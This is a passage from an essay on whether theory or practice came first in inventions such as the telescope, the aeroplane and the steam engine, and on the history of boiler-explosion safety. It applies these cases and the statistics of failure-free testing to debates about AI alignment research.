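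The choice of cases matters too. Chemists and physicists are the main users of matrix isolation and the electron microscope, so it is unsurprising that science played a large part in their origins. Five innovations is also a very small sample. The NSF and the Department of Defense each got an answer that suited them. The Department's teams found that its own programmes had paid for more than 85 per cent of the new knowledge in its weapons.

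Neither study shows how often practice comes before theory. To measure that, researchers would have to check whether anyone could explain each device when it first worked, and neither group set out to do this.

### Firms and patents

The economist Edwin Mansfield avoided some of these problems by asking firms what they could have developed without academic research. For *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), he surveyed 76 large American firms in seven industries about the new products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. He asked what share they could not have developed without substantial delay if the academic research of the previous fifteen years had not been done. The answer was about 11 per cent of products and 9 per cent of processes. For products, the share was 27 per cent in the drug industry and 1 per cent in oil.

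This is good evidence that most industrial innovation does not depend on recent academic research. But the evidence relies on estimates by executives, who may not know what their engineers read. Mansfield also asked only about recent research, so a firm could truthfully answer that it needed none while still using a theory its engineers learned as students.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones looked for older and less direct connections. In *The dual frontier* (2017) they linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research papers through the citations in both. A patent that cites a paper is one step from science, a patent that cites that patent is two steps away, and so on. They could connect 61 per cent of patents to an earlier paper this way. Of the papers that had been cited at least once, they could connect about 80 per cent to a later patent. Kellogg Insight quotes the comment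 that inventions and science interacted much more widely than expected.

Ahmadpoor and Jones's results are compatible with Mansfield's, though they seem to conflict. Ahmadpoor and Jones show that most patents have some connection to research, while Mansfield's figures suggest that few new products depend on research from the preceding fifteen years. An invention may be three citations away from a paper without needing anything in it, because people cite earlier work for many reasons and patent examiners add citations that the inventor never saw.

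Citation data also can't test the order premise, because patents cite work that already exists. If inventors made a device work in 1980 and a theorist explained it in 1990, the patent's citations wouldn't lead to the theorist's paper. So even if the result were 100 per cent, theorists could still have explained most inventions afterwards.

### Where engineers get their knowledge

Stephen Kline, an engineer, and Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian, proposed a replacement for the linear model in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986). In their chain-linked model, innovation usually starts with a possible market and a design. Engineers then work out the details, test the design, redesign it, produce it and sell it, going back to an earlier step whenever something goes wrong. Research sits alongside this chain rather than at its start. When engineers meet a problem, they first use existing knowledge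 and turn to new research only if that isn't enough.

The Hindsight findings fit this rather well. About 41 per cent of the events for the Lance missile and 60 per cent of those for the Minuteman II took place after development had begun. In at least three projects, including Lance, the Department of Defense had gone ahead after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that these assurances were not valid. Design engineers had judged what was possible from experience, or by extrapolating from it, and they needed new research when the extrapolation proved too optimistic.

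Someone can accept the chain-linked model and reject the order premise, because the model's engineers begin with existing knowledge, which may include a great deal of theory. Kline and Rosenberg deny that new research normally starts innovation, but they don't claim that engineers normally work without understanding what they are doing.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, asked what else is in the stock of knowledge. *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) describes several episodes in the history of aviation. In one, William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford tested model propellers in a wind tunnel from 1916 to 1926. No theory could predict a propeller's performance accurately enough for a designer, so they varied its shape systematically, measured each version, and published the results for designers to use. They still needed some theory, in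 the form of scaling rules, to apply measurements from a small propeller to a large one.

In another episode, pilots wanted aeroplanes that were easy and safe to fly, but nobody could say exactly what that meant. Engineers and test pilots took about 25 years to turn the wish into measurable requirements, such as how hard the pilot should have to pull on the stick to make a turn of a given tightness. They learned what to require by flying aeroplanes. This is some evidence against the view that a specification has to come before practice, although these engineers could compare many aircraft and repair or replace the bad ones.

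Vincenti's work makes the order premise harder to state. Durand and Lesley's charts weren't a theory in the physicist's sense, but a designer who used them wasn't guessing. If such charts count as theory, much of the practice that seems to have come first relied on theory. If they don't, the order premise is easier to defend, but it no longer shows that people can do without systematic understanding. Isenson similarly reported that many of the technological advances he studied owed nothing to new scientific ideas, but almost all depended on new information about materials or devices.

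### What can be said for the linear model

Balconi and colleagues call the linear model largely a straw man and argue that many criticisms of it depend on loose interpretations and unwarranted assumptions.

The evidence from Hindsight and from Mansfield shows why such a defence is worth having. A critic can use either to show that new science seldom prompts a new product, but to conclude that technology does not depend on science, he has to assume that old science doesn't count. Even on that assumption, drugs are a problem for him, since the firms in Mansfield's survey said that without recent science they would have lost or substantially delayed more than a quarter of their new drugs. The economist Christopher Freeman, in a passage that Hudson quotes in *Linear model of innovation*, thought that critics exaggerated the model's support but that the model was more than a convenient straw man.

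None of this rescues the sequence of stages. Nor does it settle the order premise, whose supporters have mostly relied on examples.

### LeCun's examples

Leaving aside the steam engine, which needs separate treatment, the telescope is LeCun's best case. Dutch spectacle makers were promoting the idea by 1608, when Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent. People had studied optics since antiquity, but nobody had used it to predict that two lenses in a tube would make distant things look near. In 1611, Johannes Kepler explained how the telescope worked.

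Kepler also proposed a better telescope, with two convex lenses, which astronomers later adopted. So theory was useful almost at once, though it could also hold people back. Isaac Newton wrongly concluded that no lens telescope could be free of coloured fringes. Around 1730 a barrister, Chester Moore Hall, had a lens made from two kinds of glass that largely removed them.

The aeroplane mostly supports LeCun too. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and Ludwig Prandtl and others worked out a usable theory of lift over the following fifteen years. Mathematicians had a theory of fluids long before that, but in its ideal form it implied that a body moving steadily through a fluid meets no resistance, so it was no help in building an aeroplane.

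Still, the Wrights did much more than tinker. They used an existing equation for lift, found that their gliders produced less lift than it predicted, and built a wind tunnel in 1901 to find out why. They tested about 200 small wings and concluded that one of the standard numbers in the equation was far too high. They had the kind of knowledge Vincenti describes. They couldn't explain lift, but they could calculate roughly how much a wing would produce.

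Whether theory came before radio depends on which theory one means. Maxwell predicted electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, Heinrich Hertz produced them in his laboratory in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi began sending messages with them in the mid-1890s. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering gives radio as an example of something people could hardly have invented without such research. But LeCun names information theory, which is about how much information a channel can carry and how to protect it from errors. Claude Shannon published that theory in 1948, when people had already been broadcasting for decades.

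LeCun and Isenson are both right. Maxwell's theory predicted that radio waves existed, and Shannon's set a limit on how well anyone could ever communicate. Practice even got ahead of Maxwell's theory for a while. In 1901 Marconi reported a signal from across the Atlantic, although the Earth's curvature should have kept radio waves travelling in straight lines from reaching the far shore. The following year Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside suggested that a layer high in the atmosphere was bending the waves back to Earth.

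Whether theory came before practice also depends on the device. Information theory came after radio but before the mobile phone. Shannon proved in 1948 that suitable codes could make errors as rare as anyone liked, as long as the sender transmitted below a certain rate. Engineers didn't find practical codes that came close to that rate until the 1990s.

### MIRI's examples, and the computer again

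MIRI's researchers have their own precedents in the work of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation, of Andrey Kolmogorov, and of Shannon on chess, so the computer serves as an example for both sides of the debate.

In 1936 Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and proved that one such machine could carry out any computation that any other could, given the right instructions. Church had reached an equivalent definition of computation by a different method. A theory of what general-purpose electronic computers could and could not do therefore existed before anyone had built one.

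This doesn't show that the engineers needed the theory. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, though he never finished building it. Konrad Zuse completed a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, apparently without knowing Turing's paper. John von Neumann, who described the design that most later computers followed, did know the paper, but historians disagree about how much it influenced him. LeCun is also right that most of computer science, including the study of which problems take impractically long to solve, came after people had computers.

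Kolmogorov's work on probability is a weak precedent for theory coming before practice. He gave probability its modern axioms in 1933, but by then gamblers and mathematicians had been calculating odds for almost three centuries, and life insurers had been using them to set premiums since the eighteenth century. His axioms did come before the AI systems that reason with probabilities, but so did all this earlier practice.

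Shannon's 1950 chess paper is a much better example. It described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves, and a practical one that looks only some way ahead and scores the positions it reaches. Programmers used the practical scheme for decades. The claim that nobody could get a machine to play without that scheme has one small exception. Around 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could win with a king and rook against a lone king by following a few fixed rules, without any search. But that endgame involves only three of the 32 pieces, and nobody found such rules for the whole game.

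### Inventions that started from theory

Neither list includes the fission bomb, one of the clearest cases in which theory led practice. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence in December 1938 that uranium nuclei split, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb made of uranium-235, one form of uranium, was possible. Nobody had then set off a nuclear explosion or even had a visible lump of uranium-235 to test. Five years later the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first exploding one of that design.

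Frisch and Peierls correctly predicted that the bomb would work but badly underestimated how much uranium it would need. They thought less than a kilogram could sustain an explosion, while a plain sphere needs about 50 kilograms. Physicists got the better figure by measuring how neutrons behave in uranium. So theory came before the device but after many experiments on nuclei, and the builders did many more as they developed it.

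The laser is another example. Albert Einstein described in 1917 how light could prompt an atom to give out more light of the same kind, and Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960. More cases on either side would not settle how often theory leads. David Edgerton complains on the site Sabers en acció that historians writing about "technology" tend to mean a very selective list of novelties at the beginning of their lives. All the examples here are famous novelties. Nobody has drawn a fair sample of useful technologies, most of which are obscure, and checked what people understood about each when it first worked.

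### How much of the order premise survives

People have often made useful technologies work before a theory explained them, as they did with the telescope and the aeroplane. The "mop-up" research in Hindsight suggests that this was fairly common even in well-funded laboratories with plenty of physicists. Developers have likewise built many working AI systems before anybody could explain them.

However, the evidence doesn't establish the "mostly" in the order premise. The statistical studies measured something else, and whether the examples support the premise depends on which theory we require. A critic could make the premise almost certainly true by requiring a complete theory, because hardly any device has had one when it first worked. A defender of theory could make it almost certainly false by accepting any relevant theory, since even the Wrights had an equation for lift.

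For alignment, the useful comparison is with the kind of theory MIRI wanted in advance, an exact account of the problem a system should solve. Prandtl's theory of lift is more like an explanation of why a particular design works, which MIRI's researchers were content to wait for, so its late arrival isn't much of an objection to them. Turing's account of computation and Shannon's account of chess are closer to what they wanted, and both came before the machines. Shannon's account of communication is also closer, but it came about a century after the telegraph, and Kolmogorov's axioms came even longer after people began calculating odds. Two of these four theories therefore came early and two came late, but LeCun and MIRI chose the examples to make opposite points.

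## When the steam engine worked, was understood and became safe

LeCun said, correctly, that people had the steam engine before they had thermodynamics. The gap was more than a century. Yudkowsky, on the theory-first side, has used the steam engine to argue the opposite, and Chris Olah of Anthropic has named a level of alignment difficulty after it. Most of the argument is about when engines began to work, but the reliability premise depends on when they became safe, which was much later.

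### From Savery to Kelvin

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and by 1712 Thomas Newcomen had a more practical engine draining a coal mine. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder below a piston, then a spray of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. The weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down, which worked the pump. Evangelista Torricelli and others had shown in the 1640s that air has weight, so one relevant theory already existed. Historians don't know how much of it reached Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon.

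For decades engineers worked without a theory of heat that could help them, because nobody had one. John Smeaton improved Newcomen's design by careful measurement. According to *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021), the engine he built at a Cornish mine in 1775 produced 72 horsepower, compared with 60 from the two engines it replaced, and burned about 60 per cent as much coal. It got about twice as much work out of each ton.

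In the early 1760s Joseph Black, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, worked out that boiling water absorbs a great deal of heat without getting hotter, and that steam gives this heat, which he called latent heat, back when it condenses. In 1763 James Watt, who made instruments for the university, was asked to repair a model Newcomen engine and found that it used far more steam than it should. Each spray of cold water chilled the whole cylinder, and much of the next charge of steam went into reheating the metal. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. He patented the idea in 1769.

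In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that an engine's maximum efficiency depends on the temperatures between which it works. He relied on the mistaken theory that heat is a fluid, called caloric, that cannot be created or destroyed. Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, in 1851 rebuilt his result on the modern view that engines turn some of their heat into work. By then people had been using Newcomen's engine for almost 140 years.

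### Ngo and Yudkowsky on early engines

The steam engine came up in a dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, published in February 2022, about whether an AI system could invent nanotechnology by shallow pattern-matching. Ngo compared the task to building a car, which has thousands of parts that each do something specific. He granted that deep principles govern engines, but thought they were "not really very crucial" for building the early ones.

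Yudkowsky replied that the history was wrong. He argued that nobody could make steam engines work without first "getting a grip on quantities of heat", and that "it didn't happen until the math was there". He thought the designers of nanotechnology would likewise need equations, or other abstract concepts, that nobody has yet. Ngo answered "Ah, interesting" and did not contest Yudkowsky's account of the steam engine.

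One reader pointed to an article that dated the beginnings of thermodynamics to a century after the invention of the steam engine, and asked whether Yudkowsky had meant something more basic or had made a mistake. Another defended Yudkowsky, arguing that earlier engines were crude and had only one profitable use, that Watt's condenser made them generally useful, and that the condenser came out of Black's research. Black was also Watt's friend, lent him money and introduced him to his first business partner. When asked for a source for the claim that Black had quantified thermodynamics before Carnot, the defender said that Black's work on heat was widely attested but that he couldn't remember where he had first read the claim.

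### What Watt owed to Black

Watt himself denied the old story that latent heat led to the condenser. In 1814 he wrote a letter about what his late friends Black and John Robison had said of his work. In *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, he recalls measuring how much cold water it took to condense the steam in his cylinder. He could not understand how so little steam heated so much water, so he asked Black, who explained latent heat to him. Watt wrote that the theory was useful for calculating how much water to inject and how much steam an engine needed, but that it "did not lead to the improvements I afterwards made". Those rested on facts people already knew, for example that steam condenses when it touches something cold.

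Watt complained that almost every later writer on latent heat had repeated the error, and some went on repeating it. *Boulton and Watt (II.)*, a Victorian biography on Minor Victorian Writers, says it is "probable" that talking to Black led Watt to begin experimenting with steam. This is a guess, and a milder claim than the one Watt rejected.

Watt's account is specific, and it is plausible that he measured something, was puzzled, and then learned the theory. But he was 78, was describing events of fifty years earlier, and had his own reputation as an inventor to think of. He also credited Black with showing him how to reason and experiment properly, which may have mattered more than any single result. John Lienhard of the University of Houston points out that most early engine builders had worked with waterwheels and thought in terms of pressure and flow, while Watt took a scientific interest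 in heat.

Ngo was right about early engines, since Newcomen's worked for half a century before anyone measured latent heat. Yudkowsky has a better case if "getting steam engines to work" means making them economical enough to power factories, because Watt did come to understand quantities of heat. But he learned this largely by experiment, and the mathematics that Yudkowsky said had to come first arrived with Carnot and his successors, decades after Watt's engines went on sale. An older Yudkowsky essay on the site Read the Sequences notes that Carnot worked strictly within the caloric theory, so the mathematics came with a false account of what heat is.

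Ngo kept to a version of his view. In an interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he observed that the industrial revolution began before anyone had a precise concept of energy. He was hopeful that people would eventually get a more precise concept of intelligence, as they had with energy.

None of this was about safety. An engine could be economical, and its builder could understand why, while its boiler was about to burst.

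### High-pressure steam

Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power from a smaller machine, but Watt thought it too dangerous. Water under pressure stays liquid well above its normal boiling point, and if the boiler tears open, some of that water turns to steam all at once and expands more than a thousandfold.

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, describes how high-pressure steam engines came into use in her early 1990s essay "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software" (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). Watt's patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in America and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines. Watt campaigned against them, which slowed their adoption in England but did not stop it.

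One of Trevithick's boilers blew up at Greenwich in September 1803. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills's explanation that the boy trained to run the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were doing their utmost to exaggerate the accident.

The worst losses were on American steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848. The historian Louis Hunter later put the number of dead at about 3,270. Most of the explosions happened on the Mississippi and the other western rivers. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 boats blown up there over three decades, and 45 in the rest of the country.

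Engineers relied mainly on two devices to prevent explosions. A safety valve is a weighted lid that lifts to let steam out when the pressure gets too high, and a fusible plug is a piece of lead that melts to let steam out if the boiler overheats. Explosions still increased. Leveson says this was because engineers did not understand what went on inside a boiler and had assumed that careful people would operate it. Many operators had little training, and they had a financial incentive to override the safety devices because higher pressure let the engine do more work. When a boiler burst, people usually blamed the operator rather than the designer.

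### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The US Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. This was probably the first federal grant for scientific research. "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power", by the historian John Burke, made the episode well known in 1966, and Leveson relies on it.

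From 1831 to 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, tested the popular explanations for boiler explosions one at a time, and at one point blew up boilers in a quarry. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes Burke's summary of the results. The team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. It also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

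Another popular theory was that cold water pumped into a boiler full of very hot steam flashed into vapour at enormous pressure. The team found that the more water they injected, the further the pressure fell. This mattered in practice because anyone who believed the theory had reason to fear refilling a boiler that was running dry.

The real danger was a boiler running dry. Practical men already knew that explosions tended to follow low water, but not why. Once the water drops below the top of the heated metal, it no longer cools the exposed iron, which softens and can fail at a pressure it would normally bear. The team also reported that the usual gauges, small taps that an engineer opened to see whether water or steam came out, did not show the true water level.

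This work involved very little theory. Bache's team had no thermodynamics to draw on, and its most valuable results were refutations of theories that people already held. The results also spread slowly. The Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers read it. In 1849 a report by the new Commissioner, Edmund Burke, included long abstracts of it, and the government printed 10,000 copies.

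### Laws, insurers and the boiler code

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, a few months after another explosion, on the *Moselle*, killed 151 people near Cincinnati. *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (Stein, 1992) describes the law's requirements as loosely worded. Federal judges appointed inspectors to examine hulls and boilers, but accidents continued.

In 1852 Congress tried again. It set precise standards for boilers, safety valves and working pressures, required operators to hold licences, and put nine supervising inspectors in charge of the system. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* says that seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the preceding eight months. That is hard to reconcile with Langlois and colleagues' data, which give 388 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1851 and 1852, so the larger figure may include fires and collisions.

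The 1852 act did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, and even on the rivers it did not prevent the worst disaster. Well over a thousand people died when the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis in April 1865. The boat was carrying several times its legal number of passengers, most of them Union soldiers returning home from Confederate prisons.

A year later a group of businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. An insurer loses money when a boiler bursts, so it has a reason to inspect boilers beforehand, and Design World credits Hartford's inspectors with setting high standards. British insurers were doing much the same. Marten, who was chief engineer of a company that inspected and insured boilers, collected many cases for the benefit of engineers in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872).

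Enforcement came earlier in Britain, and it made a large difference. Leveson reports that in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. The American population was about twice the British one, so an American was roughly 14 times as likely to die in a boiler explosion. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in the number of boilers, but very little can reflect a difference in theory, since engineers in both countries could read the same books.

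In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state drew up detailed rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a national boiler code about ten years after the accident. States and cities gradually made the code law.

For example, the code prohibits lap-seam boilers more than 20 years old in high-pressure service. Builders used to make these boilers by bending an iron plate round until its edges overlapped, then riveting them. The shell is not quite circular, so the metal beside the seam bends slightly each time the pressure rises. Over the years cracks grow there, hidden under the overlap. John Bowditch, a museum curator, gives this as the reason for the rule. The engineers who wrote it understood how the seam failed but could not predict when a particular boiler would burst, which an age limit did not require.

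### How much came from theory, experiment, materials and rules

Burke thought that an unregulated system had failed and that federal law put it right. Langlois and colleagues tested this by dividing explosions by the distance people travelled. Their yearly rates and mileages for the western rivers give these totals:

| Years | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
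|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 0.45 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 |
| 1848–52 | 8.5 | 69 | 899 | 8 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 12.5 | 29 | 232 | 2.3 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 8.3 | 18 | 346 | 2.2 | 42 |

Explosions per mile had already fallen by almost four-fifths before the 1852 act, and they fell by about 70 per cent just after it. The act therefore had a large effect, but steamboats were already getting safer. The early figures are based on only 17 explosions. Deaths per mile are erratic because one crowded boat can change them, and they more than doubled again at the end of the decade although explosions did not.

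Much of the early improvement was craft work. Langlois and colleagues quote Hunter's description of anonymous mechanics who learned to machine a shaft to hundredths of an inch instead of sixteenths, or altered a boiler so that a crew could clean it in three hours instead of six. The most important device was probably the "doctor" pump. The ordinary feed pump ran off the main shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept boiling the water away. This is why most boilers burst at or near a dock. The doctor pump had its own engine, so it could keep the boiler full while the boat was stopped.

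Better materials came into use at about the same time. Wrought iron replaced the more brittle cast iron in boiler ends, and around 1850 manufacturers produced a glass that steam did not cloud, so engineers could see the water level. The share of boats with five or more owners also fell, from 24 per cent in 1830 to 14 per cent in 1860, which may have made it easier to supervise crews.

All this makes it hard to divide the credit. The doctor pump, the glass gauge and the 10,000 copies of the Commissioner's report all arrived in the few years before the act, so some of the fall after 1852 would presumably have happened without it. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government may have done more for safety by paying for research and spreading the results than by regulating. But the act also made boat owners install gauges that many had not bothered to buy.

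Theory did contribute, although it was not the theory of heat. Engineers calculated the pressure that would burst a boiler from the strength of its plates, and Farm Collector describes insurers and accident investigators arguing over rival versions of the formula. A simple version is

*P* = *S* × *t* × *e* / *r*

where *S* is the strength of the iron, *t* its thickness, *r* the boiler's radius, and *e* the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. A typical western boiler was 42 inches across and a quarter of an inch thick. If its iron could bear 50,000 pounds per square inch and its seam was 56 per cent as strong as the plate, it would burst at about 333 pounds per square inch. Under the 1852 act such a boiler could work at no more than 110, which leaves a factor of safety of three.

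The physics behind this formula was much older than high-pressure steam, but engineers lacked good numbers to put into it. They also lacked knowledge of the causes of boiler failure it left out, such as softened iron, corrosion and hidden cracks. They got both mainly from experiments and wreckage. The factor of safety was meant to cover whatever they had missed.

Officials' use of science could also go wrong. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) describes how the Treasury introduced the Evans safety guard and the engineers who had to use it rebelled. The guard relied on an alloy that melted when the boiler overheated. Bernhardt calls the episode a "failure of scientific technology" in the subtitle.

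Engineers also did not wait for agreement about what caused explosions. Scientific American's 1869 article *Boiler Explosions* declined to discuss the "much-discussed topic" of why boilers ultimately explode, but held that the conditions of safety were few and easy to meet, and that ignoring them was criminal neglect. It admitted that some boilers exploded even though they seemed to meet every condition, and attributed most of these cases to faulty construction.

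### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wrote about boilers because she saw engineers putting computers in control of dangerous machinery faster than they were learning how software fails. She thought that rudimentary knowledge had been enough for low-pressure engines but that safe high-pressure engines needed "a deeper scientific foundation". She argued that software was reaching the point where it needed one too.

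Leveson's closest parallel to the safety valve is N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million. Hardware engineers had long used the same method against parts that wear out at random. But programmers given the same hard problem tend to make the same mistakes, and Leveson cites a series of experiments that cast doubt on the independence of the failures. By then most computerised commercial aircraft were already using the method.

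The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a grimmer example. Its designers removed the physical interlocks that were standard on such machines and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave several patients massive overdoses, some fatal, before the manufacturer put hardware safety devices back.

Leveson wanted engineers to keep designs simple enough to check while the theory was missing, rather than stop and wait for it. She called trial and error a time-tested but very slow way of gaining knowledge. She approved of a Canadian nuclear shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of code and worried about a British one with 100,000. The science she asked for included controlled experiments on whether programmers' methods worked, as well as mathematics. This is much closer to Bache's quarry experiments, or to what Rahimi and Recht wanted for machine learning, than to agent foundations.

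Her claim that safety needed deeper science is only partly right about boilers. Explosions per mile fell a long way while most of the people running the engines were still wrong about the causes. The further improvement to the British figure of 14 deaths a year took both more knowledge of how boilers fail and inspectors with the power to condemn a boiler.

### What this does for the reliability premise

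If the relevant theory is thermodynamics, the steam engine is a counterexample to the reliability premise, because it became safe only after physicists understood it. Engines worked by 1712 and physicists had the modern theory by about 1850, but boiler explosions in the United States were still killing hundreds of people a year in 1905. This doesn't give theory-first researchers much support either, because the explosions continued for decades after the theory was complete, and things other than the theory did most to stop them.

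A critic of theory-first research can fairly reply that thermodynamics explains why an engine is efficient, not why its boiler bursts. If the relevant theory is one that explains bursting, the western steamboats support the critic, because they became several times safer before most engineers had such a theory. How strongly they support the critic depends on how safe a machine must be to count as reliable. At the 1848–52 rate, someone who travelled 1,000 miles had about a 1 in 9,400 chance of dying in an explosion. Many people accepted that risk, which was of the same order as the risk of driving in the first half of the twentieth century, but few would now call such a machine safe.

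Learning this way also killed more people than the falling death rate suggests. Between the late 1820s and 1848–52, deaths per mile almost halved, but the number of deaths rose tenfold because passengers travelled nineteen times as many miles in total. Adding the deaths on the *Sultana* to the Patent Commissioner's estimate gives more than 3,500 deaths on American steamboats, without counting the years from 1849 to 1864 or any factory or railway.

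Not all of those deaths were due to the lack of a theory. Bache's team needed boilers, instruments, money and a quarry, and somebody could have done almost all of its work twenty years earlier. Few people on the rivers could read the results until thirteen years after the team reported. A good part of the toll came from learning through accidents on passenger boats what deliberate tests could have shown.

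Such tests were informative because a boiler bursts in a quarry for much the same reasons as on the Mississippi. They could also be run without anyone standing next to the boiler. An AI developer who wants to follow Bache's example needs a test in which the system fails as it would in use, but without doing the same harm.

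## Inventing a system versus having grounds to trust it

Defenders of theory-first research can reply that the historians' critique of the linear model describes how people arrive at designs, whereas alignment researchers are asking what would justify relying on a design, however its makers arrived at it. For example, the owner of a Mississippi steamboat in 1840 knew that his boiler worked because it had taken him to New Orleans and back, but he had much weaker grounds for believing that it would do so again.

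Philosophers of science have separated these questions since at least 1938, when Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery from the context of justification. If a chemist thinks of a new drug in a dream, the regulator will still judge it by trial results. Similarly, developers might stumble on an AI system by tinkering and later find excellent reasons to trust it, or derive one from an elegant theory and have no good evidence that it is safe. If this reply succeeds, the order premise could be true without counting against an agenda that aims to justify trust.

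### Test results, explanations and guarantees

The owner of a lift might trust it because of a test result, such as ten years of running without an accident. She might also have an explanation of why it is safe, such as knowing that a spring pushes the brakes into the guide rails if the cable snaps. Or an engineer might have given her a guarantee by calculating that the brakes will stop the car within a metre for any load up to 1,000 kilograms, as long as the steel has its rated strength. The guarantee has a specification (stopping within a metre) and assumptions (the load and the strength of the steel).

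An owner with only the ten-year record knows little about what would happen under a heavier load or with a broken cable, if neither has occurred. Someone with the explanation can work out what to expect in cases nobody has tried. For example, someone who knew how Bird and Layzell's oscillator worked could have predicted that it would fail in an empty room.

Explanations can be wrong, so they need tests of their own. Many engineers on the rivers had explanations for why boilers burst, and Bache's team showed that several were false. MIRI wants both an explanation and tests for smarter-than-human systems. Whether that is too demanding depends on how much testing can establish without an explanation.

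### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we look for the *p* at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

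(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the most a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence is that the system fails less than about three times in a thousand.

Regulators often want much more than that. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the same formula, it would take about three billion hours of failure-free operation to show this, or 342,000 years for a single machine.

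In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA considered a stricter case, a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

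Butler and Finelli also considered iterative design. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from almost every input to fewer than one in a thousand. Extending the trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Programmers find the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The paper adds that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

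AI developers have an advantage here because they can run many copies of a system cheaply. Suppose a company wants to know how often its AI office agent will leak a client's files. It runs a million test tasks and sees no leaks, so the upper bound on the leak rate is three in a million. If customers then give the agent 50 million tasks a day, that bound allows 150 leaks a day. To show that it should expect less than one a day, the company needs 150 million clean trials. At ten cents each, those would cost $15 million, which a large developer could afford.

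If the failure is so bad that the company wants to expect fewer than one such failure in ten years, it would need about 550 billion clean trials, at a cost of $55 billion. The number of tests has to be three times the number of uses over the whole period. Butler and Finelli found a similar exception for slow systems. A program that receives one input a day, but that testers can run in a tenth of a second, could meet their target after about 16 months of testing. They warned that testers also have to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. If an AI system is more capable than its testers, checking its answers could be harder than running the tests.

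Practice can still produce very reliable machines. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which contained complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could have shown this reliability by testing beforehand. They calculate that if an observer with no prior opinion sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, he should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a million hours after the same test, he must have been nearly that confident before the test began.

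Such a prior belief can be reasonable in other kinds of engineering. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers there use tried design methods based on a well-understood theory of how the system will behave. This supports the reply well, because when a test can't be long enough, theory is one of the few things that could justify the rest of the confidence. Safety engineers widely recognise this limit of testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest level while noting that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

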